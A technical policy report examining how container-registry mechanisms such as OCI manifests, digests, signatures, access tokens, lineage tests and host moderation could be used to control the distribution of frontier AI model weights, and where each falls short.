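# Container registries as a model for controlling the distribution of frontier AI model weights

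## What a registry does and what controlling distribution would mean

A container registry is a server that stores packaged software and supplies it over a network. Its operator decides who may upload or download packages and can record each transfer. Software companies use registries to move programs from the machines where engineers build them to the machines that run them. AI developers now move models in much the same way, through registries or through model hosts such as Hugging Face, which store models and offer them for download. This raises the question of whether registry controls could also govern who obtains the most capable, or "frontier", AI models.

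A control on distribution would apply to a model's weights, the files of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that further training can remove a model's safeguards, and that one person who does this can pass the altered version to many others.

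### Weights as files

Model weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. Their size is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Transferring them takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is common in a data centre, and about 22 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

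Real models fall in this range. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter. Downloading it at 10 gigabits per second takes about 21 minutes. The weights in a Hugging Face copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* are in 96 files, most of them around 17 gigabytes, and together they fit on one ordinary hard drive.

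Running such a model is harder than copying it. Dell's catalogue entry for Kimi K3 lists a data-centre server with NVIDIA B300 chips as the compatible machine. Tse and colleagues conclude that, for the largest models, the risk of malicious use lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That means there are fewer people to guard against, but it doesn't slow copying.

### Images, manifests and digests

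Registries developed around container images. *What is an image?*, by Docker, whose tools made containers common, defines an image as a standard package with all the files, libraries and settings a program needs to run. An image consists of layers, each a set of changes to files. Nobody can modify an image once it exists, so a developer who wants a change makes a new one. Images are usually small next to frontier models. Docker's demonstration image, welcome-to-docker, takes up 29.7 megabytes, and Kimi K3 is roughly fifty thousand times as large.

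A registry is the whole service, and a repository is a named collection within it, usually the successive versions of one image. People often use the two terms interchangeably. An artifact is anything a registry stores, such as an image or a set of model weights.

Most registries follow a common standard written by the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an open-source community that writes standards for containers. The OCI started work on it in April 2018, based it on Docker's existing protocol, and announced the finished version in *OCI Distribution Specification v1.0* (2021). Under this standard, a registry holds blobs, which are stored files, and manifests, which are short documents that each list the blobs making up one artifact. A tag is a readable label, such as "latest", that points to a manifest. The owner of the repository can later move the tag to a different manifest.

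A manifest lists each blob by its digest, which a program computes by running the file's bytes through a hash function, normally SHA-256. SHA-256 turns input of any length into 256 bits, which are written as 64 characters after the prefix "sha256:". The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single byte gives a different one, so the digest serves both as the file's address in the registry and as a test of whether the file arrived intact.

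### A pull and a push, request by request

Pulling an artifact means downloading it, and pushing one means uploading it. When a user enters the command to pull welcome-to-docker, the client (the program on the user's machine) sends the registry a series of web requests. Most are GET requests, which fetch something. A HEAD request only checks whether something exists.

1. *Version check.* The client sends a GET request to the path `/v2/`. In the original protocol from Docker, a reply of 200 means that the server supports the protocol, 401 that the client must first show authorisation, and 404 that the client should assume the server does not support it.

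2. *Authentication.* A 401 reply carries the address of a token server and a "scope", which consists of a repository and the actions that the client wants to perform there. The client contacts the token server, with the user's credentials or without any. As Docker's *Registry authentication* sets out, the token server looks up the user's rights and returns a token covering only those actions that the user both requested and holds. Someone who asks for pull and push but has only pull rights receives a token for pull. The token lasts 60 seconds unless the server states another period. The client then repeats its request with the token attached, and the registry checks it.

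3. *Manifest.* The client requests the manifest by repository name and tag, or by digest. Here the user named no tag, so the client asks for "latest". Many images exist in several versions for different processors. In that case the first reply is a list of manifests, and the client picks the right one and asks again.

4. *Blobs.* The client requests each blob in the manifest by its digest. Docker's *Registry API 2* recommends a HEAD request before each download. The demonstration image has eight layers, so this step repeats eight times, and once more for a small configuration file. The registry may redirect the client to another server for the bytes themselves, and after a broken connection the client can ask for only the part that is missing.

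5. *Verification.* The client recomputes the digest of what it received. If C is the received bytes and H is the hash function, the file passes when "sha256:" followed by H(C) equals the digest in the manifest. The standard recommends this check to clients but does not oblige them to make it.

Authentication is the only step in which the user's identity matters. The Open Container Initiative's *oci distribution spec* defines error codes for "authentication required" and "access denied" but treats the method of authentication as outside its scope, so two registries can follow the same standard and give access to quite different people. Docker Hub includes this step even for public images, issuing tokens to users who have no account.

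According to the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors*, a client that got a digest securely can safely download the matching content from an insecure source, because it can detect any tampering. This is convenient for distributing software, but it makes a model harder to restrict, since a recipient can prove that a copy from an unknown server matches the original byte for byte.

A push runs in the opposite order, with the blobs first and the manifest last. The client gets a token that permits pushing and sends a HEAD request for each blob's digest. If the repository already holds the blob, the client skips it. Otherwise the client opens an upload session with a POST request, the registry replies with a location, and the client sends the bytes there in a PUT request that states the digest. For large files it can send the bytes in chunks and resume after an interruption, which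 matters when one file is 17 gigabytes. The standard has an error code for bytes that don't match the stated digest.

The client then uploads the manifest, usually under a tag. The registry may reject a manifest that lists blobs it does not hold. Once it accepts the manifest, anyone with pull rights can fetch the artifact by name. A convenient time for an operator to inspect an upload is therefore after all the files have arrived but before any tag points to them.

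The files in this sequence need not be software. In iximiuz Labs' tutorial *How Container Registries Work*, the reader uploads a single arbitrary file with a few commands, fetches it from a second machine and compares the digests. The standard is designed to accept any type of content, and container tools already deliver model weights. For example, the Hugging Face page with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) also gives a one-line Docker command for running the model.

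### Public registries, private registries and government lists

Docker Hub is the best-known public registry. Anyone can use it, and Docker's tools contact it unless the user names another. A private registry serves one organisation. Docker's *What is a registry?* gives Harbor as an example of registry software that an organisation can run itself, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer private registries as cloud services. Red Hat's *What is a container registry?* presents access control and privacy as the main reasons growing organisations move to private registries. Docker Hub also sells private repositories, so the distinction is not absolute. The main difference for control is that the organisation whose files are at stake sets the rules on a private registry, whereas a company serving the general public sets them on a public one.

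Model hosts resemble public registries in this respect. Hugging Face counts more than 2 million models on its Hub, in repositories that use the version-control system Git. A host that large may be a chokepoint, meaning that most transfers must pass through it and refusing them there has an effect. But anyone can set up a registry, even on a laptop, using the same protocol.

In this report, "registry" always means the server that stores and supplies the files. In AI policy, the word often means a government list on which developers enter their models, with details such as the owner and safety test results. Such a list holds information about models but does not store or distribute their weights.

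### Three release situations

What a registry could do for model weights depends on how widely the developer has already released them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes release options ranging from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published in full with their data and code.

With an API-only model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5, users send queries over a network and the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune its model through an API without giving them the weights. The weights still have to move from the training cluster to the data centres that answer queries, and engineers need access along the way, so the developer has to guard against intruders and against insiders who exceed their permissions. Because every query passes through its own systems, the developer can also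 restrict access, watch for abuse and roll back a release. Tse and colleagues point out that many existing risk-management procedures assume the developer has these powers.

In a gated release, the developer lets approved users download the weights. Hugging Face offers this as a standard feature called gated models. The developer, or the host acting for it, can know who received the weights, but each recipient then holds a complete copy. A gate is a real restriction if it checks identities and turns some people away, but it hardly restricts access at all if it admits everyone who fills in a form.

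Open release means that anyone may download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Most such models are "open-weight" rather than fully "open source", because their developers don't release the training data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, that set these models apart: broader access, greater scope for customisation, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and the developer's inability to monitor use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise treats it as a basic fact that released weights cannot be recalled. Copies also spread fast; on the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

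These models can also be strong. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical biology questions relevant to weapons risk, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. A developer can move a model from API-only to gated release, and from gated to open release, at any time, but Tse and colleagues stress that it cannot go back once the weights are public.

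### Five things a control might do

"Controlling distribution" can mean several different things, and a proposal that promises one of them may deliver nothing on the others.

A control might *identify* a model by establishing whether the files someone wants to transfer are the ones it covers. Registries use the digest for this. It might *refuse* a transfer, which a registry does by withholding a token for push or pull. Refusal requires a policy on who qualifies as well as a mechanism, and the OCI standard supplies neither the policy nor the method of checking who is asking. It might *record* the transfer, so that someone can later see which account took which files and when. Registries can log requests and send notifications of them to other systems.

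A registry might *withdraw* a model it already offers. The standard includes requests for deleting tags, manifests and blobs, though a registry may leave deletion switched off. A registry might also *limit copies made after a download*, but the protocol has no request for this because the exchange between client and registry ends once the last blob has arrived. Any limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the hardware that runs the model or a contract. Moonshot tries to set a limit by contract in its licence for Kimi K3. A company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than 20 million dollars over twelve months.

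The five depend on one another. An operator cannot refuse a model it does not recognise, and a developer who withdraws a model can warn the people who hold copies only if somebody recorded who they were. Their importance also depends on whether and how the model is released. A developer guarding unreleased weights cares most about refusing transfers and about copies that insiders might make. In an open release, anyone may download the weights, so refusal matters only if the developer, the host or a government later changes its mind, and by then other people hold the files.

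## Identifying a model and its altered copies

Developers already package models and distribute them through container registries, as they do with software. According to Docker's documentation, Docker Model Runner, a tool for running models on a user's own machine, packages weights as OCI artifacts and pushes them to Docker Hub or any other compatible registry. It accepts the two dominant file formats, Safetensors and GGUF. Developers mostly use Safetensors for training and fine-tuning, and GGUF for compressed models that run on ordinary computers. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* that these two formats made up over 90% of model storage on Hugging Face.

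Recognising the files, which a registry must do before it can refuse them, is easy for exact copies and much harder for altered ones.

### What the manifest of a packaged model contains

Docker gives Google's Gemma 3 as an example. Its manifest lists three blobs: a 372-byte configuration file, a 2.49-gigabyte GGUF file and an 8,346-byte licence. It gives each blob's size, digest and media type, a label for the kind of content. The configuration file gives the model's architecture, parameter count (3.88 billion), compression method and time of packaging.

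Docker stores each weight file raw, without a file name or modification date, so the file produces the same blob no matter who packages it. The layers of a container image are archives that include such details, so two builds of the same program can easily have different digests. This makes unaltered weights easier to match than unaltered software.

The manifest's digest, which Docker Model Runner uses as the model's ID, is less stable than the digest of a weight file. The manifest lists the configuration file by digest, and that file includes the time of packaging, so two people who package the same weights can get different IDs. Docker's packaging command can also repackage an existing model with, for example, a different limit on how much text it takes in at once. A block list should therefore contain the digests of weight files, not model IDs. It should leave out the digests of licence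 files, which many permitted models share.

ModelPack is a vendor-neutral specification meant to standardise all this across tools. It comes from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source body, and its maintainers work at companies including Red Hat, Nutanix and Ant. Docker had its own format, but according to CNCF the two groups worked together so that users of Docker Model Runner can now choose ModelPack with a single option when they package a model. Docker's *modelpack* (2026), a code package released that January, also lets Model Runner pull, store and run ModelPack artifacts without converting them.

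ModelPack's configuration file has fields that would help an operator trace a model, such as its family, vendor, licence, source address and numerical precision. Docker's code makes these fields optional, and converting the file to Docker's own format drops some of them. The specification also treats model files as "opaque binaries" (CNCF, 2025), so nothing in it checks the labels against the weights. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) includes an example manifest, presumably a mock-up, that is well formed even though the model's name does not match the size of its weights. The name implies half a billion parameters, but the two weight files listed add up to 9.3 gigabytes, several times too much for a model of that size.

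### What a digest proves

A matching digest identifies an exact copy, but a different digest shows only that at least one byte differs. The two files may still hold the same weights, or different weights that give the model the same abilities.

Suppose a developer publishes a model as three Safetensors files and a registry puts the files' digests on a block list. Each file consists of a short header and a series of tensors, which are named blocks of numbers. The table shows what happens when someone uploads the model again after various changes.

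| What the uploader does | Manifest digest | Digests of the weight files | Does the block list match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole artifact to a new repository | Same | All the same | Yes |
| Repackages the files with a new date or licence | Changes | All the same | Yes |
| Re-saves the same numbers as four files | Changes | All change | No |
| Fine-tunes only tensors in the third file | Changes | Third changes | Yes, on two files |
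| Fine-tunes every tensor | Changes | All change | No |
| Uploads only an adapter | New | Original files absent | No |
| Compresses the weights to 4 bits each | Changes | All change | No |

An adapter is a small file of adjustments that users load on top of a model's original weights. The uploader relies on users getting those weights elsewhere. Wang and colleagues counted 388 adapters, or 22%, in a random sample of 1,742 language-model repositories on Hugging Face.

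Re-saving is the most awkward case for a block list because it can change a file's digest without changing the model. A new line of metadata in the header is enough. Hashing each tensor separately, as Wang and colleagues do to save storage, identifies the model despite changes to its metadata, and also catches copies in which only some of the tensors have been retrained. It doesn't catch compressed or fully fine-tuned copies. It can also miss a plain change of format, since the usual converter from Safetensors to GGUF reorders rows in some tensors of Llama-type models. Anyone can evade either method by slightly altering one number in each tensor, with no noticeable effect on the model.

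If the blocked model is a fine-tune of a permitted one, the two may have some identical files or tensors, and a list that blocks partial matches would block both models if it included them.

An operator cannot reliably block compressed copies of a blocked model by compressing the model itself and listing the resulting digests. Liu and Tsai (2026) show why in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They compressed one model on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine, using the same software release and four compression types. The two machines produced different bytes for three of the four types. The cause was a compiler setting that fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds slightly differently. With the setting switched off, all four types matched.

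Publishers rarely give enough detail for others to reproduce their compressed files. Of 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined in August 2026, none recorded the build environment. When they tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the repositories using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced the weights in one. The total rose to seven after they found the right compiler setting and read the exact recipe from the published files. An operator trying to predict a copy before anyone publishes it would have no such file to read, so it is more practical to add the digests of widely used compressed copies as they appear.

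### How common copies and derivatives are

Exact copies are common enough to make digest matching worthwhile. Wang and colleagues hashed the model files in all public repositories on Hugging Face and found that 1.18 million of 5.69 million files, or 21%, duplicated another file. A third of repositories contained at least one duplicate, often because users had re-uploaded a popular model unchanged. The duplicates were smaller than average, taking up only 8% of the storage.

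Model hosts also already have most of the tools they need to check uploads against a block list. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 digest for large weight files, as on the page for digiplay's *mangledMerge_v3.safetensors*. Civitai, a host best known for image models, lets anyone look up a model version by the hash of its file, according to Civitai's *Reference*. Checking each new upload would add little work.

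Altered copies are a larger category. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models in early 2025, which was 99.6% of the language models they could classify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used a snapshot of 1.86 million models of all kinds and linked each one to the parent named in its metadata. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations, and some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep. The study included only relationships that uploaders had declared, so the real families are larger.

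Many users never download the developer's own files. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once per model per day. Among models less than a year old, three groups that mainly repackage or compress other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads in the final year. Compressed models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. A block list containing only the digests of the original files would miss these downloads. But a few well-known groups supply so many of them that an operator could cover a good part by listing those groups' files or asking the groups to cooperate.

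### Signatures and statements of origin

A signature can show who made a file, which a digest alone cannot. The publisher computes the digest of every file in the model and signs the list of digests with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list came from the holder of the private key and that no file has changed since it was signed. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, ties the signature to a login and records it in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) describes.

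Registries can store signatures alongside a model. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024) introduced a "subject" field that lets a small artifact, such as a signature, point to the digest of a larger one. Publishers can therefore add a signature later without altering the model or its digest. A client can query the registry for everything that points to a given model.

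Under SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, a provenance statement covers who built an artifact, the instructions and settings they used, and the digests of the inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For models, the input digests are the useful part. If an honest publisher compresses a model and states the digest of the original weights, a registry can link the compressed model to the original even though their files have no bytes in common.

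The registry still has to trust the publisher's statement that a compressed file came from a particular original. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on the file shows who published it but not that it came from the stated original, and a publisher who has inserted a backdoor can sign the result just as validly. Verifying the statement would require repeating the compression and getting the same bytes, which is rarely possible at present. A person evading a block list can also leave the statement out.

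For this reason signatures work better for admitting known models than for excluding forbidden ones. Qi and colleagues explain that the registry software Harbor can block the distribution of artifacts that lack a valid signature. This rule is reasonable in a private registry, where the organisation knows everyone who uploads, but on a public host it would exclude many harmless hobbyists. Users also seldom benefit from existing signatures. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking the signatures on download was still a manual step.

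### Declared parents

The simplest way to find a model's derivatives is to ask uploaders which model they started from. On Hugging Face, they can name this parent in a metadata field called `base_model`, or list several parents if they merged models by combining their weights. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the site then labels the relationship as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised (compressed) version or merge, and lets users search for all of a parent's derivatives.

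The field for naming a model's parent is optional, and Hugging Face does not verify it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the site named a parent, though some of the rest were trained from scratch. Declared parents are useful for notifying people or for finding derivatives whose makers have no reason to hide the parent, but they don't help against someone who expects that naming the parent would get the upload refused.

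Even when a model's parent is declared accurately, the parent's licence conditions may not carry over. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

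A host has the weights of every model it stores, so it can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each number only slightly, whereas two models trained separately have unrelated numbers even if their architecture is the same. Wang and colleagues measure this with a "bit distance". For two models with n numbers each, w and v, it is

D(w, v) = (1/n) × Σ H(wᵢ, vᵢ),

where H counts the bits that differ between the two numbers at position i. With a cut-off of 4 bits per number, the test correctly judged whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time. Close relatives are hard to tell apart this way. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which Meta released as separate models, are themselves about 4 bits apart.

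Newer tests combine several signals. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a 15-gigabyte model. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, compares the samples in four ways and converts the results into a probability that one model descends from another. It reports a match at 90% or above and classifies anything between 50% and 90% as unresolved.

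Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on models whose makers had documented the parent. It identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and gave no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. It also works on compressed copies, which digests can't match to the original. A 4-bit copy of the model Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original on one of the four signals, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

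Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parent models, and the tool uses this to analyse merges. If y is the sample from the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on are the samples from the candidate parents, then y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the coefficients α add up to one. Fitting these coefficients estimates each parent's share of the merge. For a merge of three models in published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but the tool labelled the result ambiguous because two of the parents were so alike. The tool also needs a list of candidate parents to start from.

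*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports similarly strong results with a different method, which subtracts the structure that all networks of a given type acquire in training and compares what remains. On the paper's benchmarks, every fine-tuned, pruned or compressed descendant scored higher than every unrelated model. However, those benchmarks used small networks and GPT-2-type models, and a separate test included only ten public Llama 2 models.

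Perfect scores on samples this small are weak evidence of how a test would perform across a whole host. A test with no false matches in 107 comparisons could still have a false-match rate as high as 2.8% (at 95% confidence). Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month in 2025, so at that upper limit each model on the block list could produce some 2,800 false matches a month. The real figure may be far lower, but nobody has measured it. Computing time is a smaller problem, since a scan takes about two minutes and five machines running continuously could keep up with that many uploads. It seems sensible to have a person review each matched upload rather than refuse it automatically.

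People will also dispute the results. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, and Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the number meant little until people compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Most of these scores are also symmetric, meaning they are the same whichever model comes first. They can therefore show that two models are related but not which is the parent, as *Witness Overlap* (2026) points out. If the blocked model is a fine-tune of a freely available one, a symmetric test may also flag the original and all its other descendants. *Witness Overlap* proposes using a third model from the same family to determine which of the two is the parent.

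Deliberate disguise is harder to detect. Someone can reorder or rotate a network's weights so that its outputs stay the same but direct comparison finds no resemblance. This defeats three of modelDNA's four signals. The fourth is designed to survive it, but Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that the tool can withstand a determined adversary, and they cite published attacks on fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. Changing the number of layers can be enough to prevent a match. The tool found none for SOLAR 10.7B, which its makers built by extending a 32-layer network to 48 layers.

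If the suspect model is available only through an API, an investigator has to compare outputs instead of weights. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and several unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect's outputs match the supposed parent's more often than those of any unrelated model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that this method also does not show which model was derived from the other.

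No comparison of weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model may acquire many of the same abilities, but its weights are unrelated to the original's. Thakur and Khoury count it as a success that their test separates distilled models from true descendants, and that is the right result in a dispute over copied weights. But if the block list is meant to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, the test would let through a distilled copy that may be just as dangerous.

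## Deciding who may upload and download

An operator who can recognise a model also needs rules about who may transfer it. Registries can set these rules precisely, but they attach permissions to accounts and repositories, not to files. An account with write access to a repository can therefore upload any file to it, including the weights of a model the operator wants to keep out.

### Permission to upload

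To push, a client needs a token that is limited to a repository and to certain actions there. In Docker's example, a user called jlhawn wants to push to the repository samalba/my-app, and the scope is `repository:samalba/my-app:pull,push`. If jlhawn has no rights there, the token server still issues a token, but it permits no actions and the registry rejects the push.

The token server can be separate from the registry, so an organisation can change who has access without touching the machines that hold the weights. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, though the token in Docker's sample reply lasts an hour. A client can also ask for a refresh token, which never expires and can be exchanged for new tokens. Someone who has lost their access rights may still hold a refresh token, so the token server needs to check those rights again at every exchange.

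The scope has no field for a digest, so a token can't permit one file and exclude another. The system's protection therefore depends on who can get push rights to a repository, which differs between Docker Hub, Harbor and Hugging Face.

On Docker Hub, every user and organisation has a namespace, which forms the first part of a repository's name (samalba in the example). According to Docker's *Access management*, the owner of a personal repository can add collaborators, who may push and pull but not delete the repository, make it public or add other people. Organisations give permissions to teams and to access tokens instead. These rules stop outsiders from tampering with a repository, but a user can still open a new repository in their own namespace and push someone else's model to it.

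Harbor, registry software that organisations run themselves, groups repositories into projects and gives each member of a project a role. The table shows the main permissions listed in Harbor's *User Permissions By Role*. Older versions call the Maintainer role "Master".

| Role | Pull | Push | Delete | See project logs | Add or remove members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Guest | Yes | No | No | No | No |
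| Guest | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maintainer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Project Admin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Harbor's *Managing Users* suggests the Limited Guest role for people from different organisations who share a project. A developer could use this role to give an outside evaluator a model without showing the evaluator who else has access.

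Every built-in Harbor role that can push can also pull. A training cluster that only needs to upload finished weights could therefore also download everything else in the project. This limitation comes from Harbor's roles, since Docker's token protocol allows a client to request push alone. In newer versions, a system administrator can define custom roles, which may remove this limitation.

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can create a repository and publish a model in it. The company controls uploads mostly by moderating them after they are published.

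### Moderation on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examined how three sites handled controversial uploads. Most of its evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, so the sites' current rules may differ. Because Gorwa and Veale picked their cases to illustrate problems, the study can't show how often harmful uploads go unnoticed.

Their best-known case is GPT-4chan. In the summer of 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He had the model post more than 30,000 messages there and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features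 that let visitors try it or deploy it with one click. The staff then decided to block access completely. One of them explained that they could not find a licence or gate that would restrict the model to research.

Hugging Face wrote more detailed rules over the following year. By mid-2023 it restricted content including malware, sexual content made without consent and content promoting weapons development. Many of these rules depend on what someone designed a model for or what people have done with it. The usual worry about frontier models is that a general-purpose model could help with weapons development even if it doesn't promote it, and such a model is hard to fit under these rules.

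Hugging Face also enforces licences. In August 2023 it removed a model that could make a synthetic voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. It cited a clause in the licence of the underlying voice software that prohibited political activities. Hugging Face at first redacted the takedown request. After press coverage it said that the rightsholder had made the request, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure. In 2021 GitHub had received similar requests from China that cited Chinese law, and it apparently declined to remove the repositories worldwide.

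GitHub has a longer record because it has hosted hacking tools for years. In 2021 it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, at a time when hacking groups were already using those flaws. Security researchers objected that publishing such code once a fix is out is normal practice and helps defenders test their systems. GitHub consulted its users and settled on a narrower rule aimed at people who use its servers to deliver malware during an attack.

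GitHub was less successful with DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude images of women. Its creator took it down in 2019 after an outcry, but others reverse-engineered the model and uploaded copies. GitHub removed those quickly, but Gorwa and Veale found several copycat repositories on the site in autumn 2023. GitHub took a milder measure with a face-swapping tool in 2018, requiring people to log in to download it, and seems to have dropped the requirement the following year.

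Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. In mid-2023 it banned sexual images of real people and began running uploaded images through an automated classifier. It also promised that a person would review new images from any model "marked as representing" a real person or a minor, but this safeguard is weak because the uploader does the marking. Some users responded to the new rules by downloading models in bulk before Civitai could remove them. In 2024 Civitai launched Vault, a storage feature that lets users keep access to models it has deleted.

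Gorwa and Veale conclude that hosts would rather add obstacles than remove a model outright, at least where the model has some beneficial use. They are sceptical of basing moderation on licences because the terms vary and are often vague, and because a licence doesn't regulate the upload of the original model. If hosts do enforce licences, Gorwa and Veale think they should recognise only a pre-approved list with enforceable terms. They also suggest searching model descriptions for warning signs, employing staff to look for dangerous models, and creating "evidence packs", standard forms setting out what a complainant must show about a model's capacity for harm or its misuse. They do not think a host can or should analyse every model for every harm; Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees at the time.

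Frontier weights are in one way easier to control than these cases, because few organisations can train such a model and its files are far larger than most uploads. A host could hold any repository above, say, 500 gigabytes until someone has checked the digests and the uploader's identity. That would cover an unaltered copy of Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, but would miss adapters and smaller compressed versions. An uploader could also split the files between several repositories, so the host would have to add up uploads by account.

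Strict hosts may also lose uploaders to lenient ones. Gorwa and Veale mention Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer marketplace launched in 2023 and designed so that nobody could moderate it. Such alternatives limit what a ban on one host can achieve, but moderation on the large hosts still matters because most people look for models there.

### Marking files that others should not upload

Another approach is to mark the files themselves as ones that other people's software should not upload. Container registries had such a mark for several years. The OCI called the marked files "non-distributable layers", and others called them "foreign layers".

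The mark came from Microsoft's licence for Windows. Every Windows container image has a layer of Windows at the bottom, and the licence didn't allow customers to pass this layer on outside their organisation. Microsoft worked with the Docker community on a solution: when a customer pushed an image, the client left out the Windows layer and included a link to Microsoft's registry. Anyone who later ran the image got the customer's layers from the customer's registry and the Windows layer from Microsoft.

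For model weights, the equivalent would be a fine-tuned model whose manifest points to the original developer's registry for the base weights. The developer would see every new download and could refuse some. An adapter already works much the same way, since its users have to get the base model separately.

The mark was only an instruction to the client, however. Docker later added a setting, `allow-nondistributable-artifacts`, that let a client push the marked layers to chosen registries. This had a legitimate use, because the licence came to permit copies in private registries, but no technical control limited the setting to that use. The licence and the prospect of Microsoft enforcing it kept customers from passing Windows on.

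Microsoft lifted the restriction in 2022, and the Open Container Initiative (OCI) then deprecated the mark, saying that its main use had disappeared and that it "breaks many scenarios, including air-gapped network support". A machine on an air-gapped network has no internet connection, so it can't fetch a missing layer from Microsoft. NWhitehead (2023) announced on Microsoft's behalf that it had removed foreign layers from its images, and added that customers wanted to ship complete applications and keep copies close to their own machines. Docker switched off the setting in version 28.

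Nobody gave evasion as a reason for dropping the mark, so this history doesn't show whether customers ignored it. The mark did cause difficulties for customers who obeyed it. Hospitals, laboratories and government agencies that want to run a model on an isolated network would face the same difficulties, and they are often the users with the best security. A developer who revived the idea for weights would probably have to allow exceptions for them, and each exception would create a complete copy outside the developer's control.

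### Private repositories and company filters

The simplest restriction on downloads is a private repository. On Docker Hub, a private repository doesn't appear in search results, and only people with permission can pull from it. Docker also sells a service called gated distribution for companies that supply software to outside customers. The publisher invites each customer by email. After signing in with a Docker account, the customer can pull from the chosen repository but not push to it. The customer doesn't join the publisher's organisation and can't see its other repositories or its staff.

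Email invitations would suit a developer giving weights to a few dozen partners, because the developer knows whom it is inviting and usually has a contract with them. Accepting an invitation proves only that someone controls the email account. The developer checks the partner's identity beforehand, when the two companies negotiate.

Docker's *Registry Access Management* describes how a company can restrict which registries its own staff can reach. An administrator lists up to 100 allowed registries or domains, and Docker Desktop, the program on each employee's computer, blocks pushes to and pulls from any other. Docker presents this as protection against employees pulling malicious software or pushing sensitive data and intellectual property to a registry that someone has just set up. An AI company could use it to reduce the risk of staff pushing weights to an unapproved registry.

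The filter checks server names, not repositories or content. If the list includes Docker Hub, as it does by default, an employee can still push weights to a personal repository there. Some registries redirect downloads to general storage services, which the administrator also has to permit. Docker gives the example of Amazon's `s3.amazonaws.com`, where many unrelated customers keep files.

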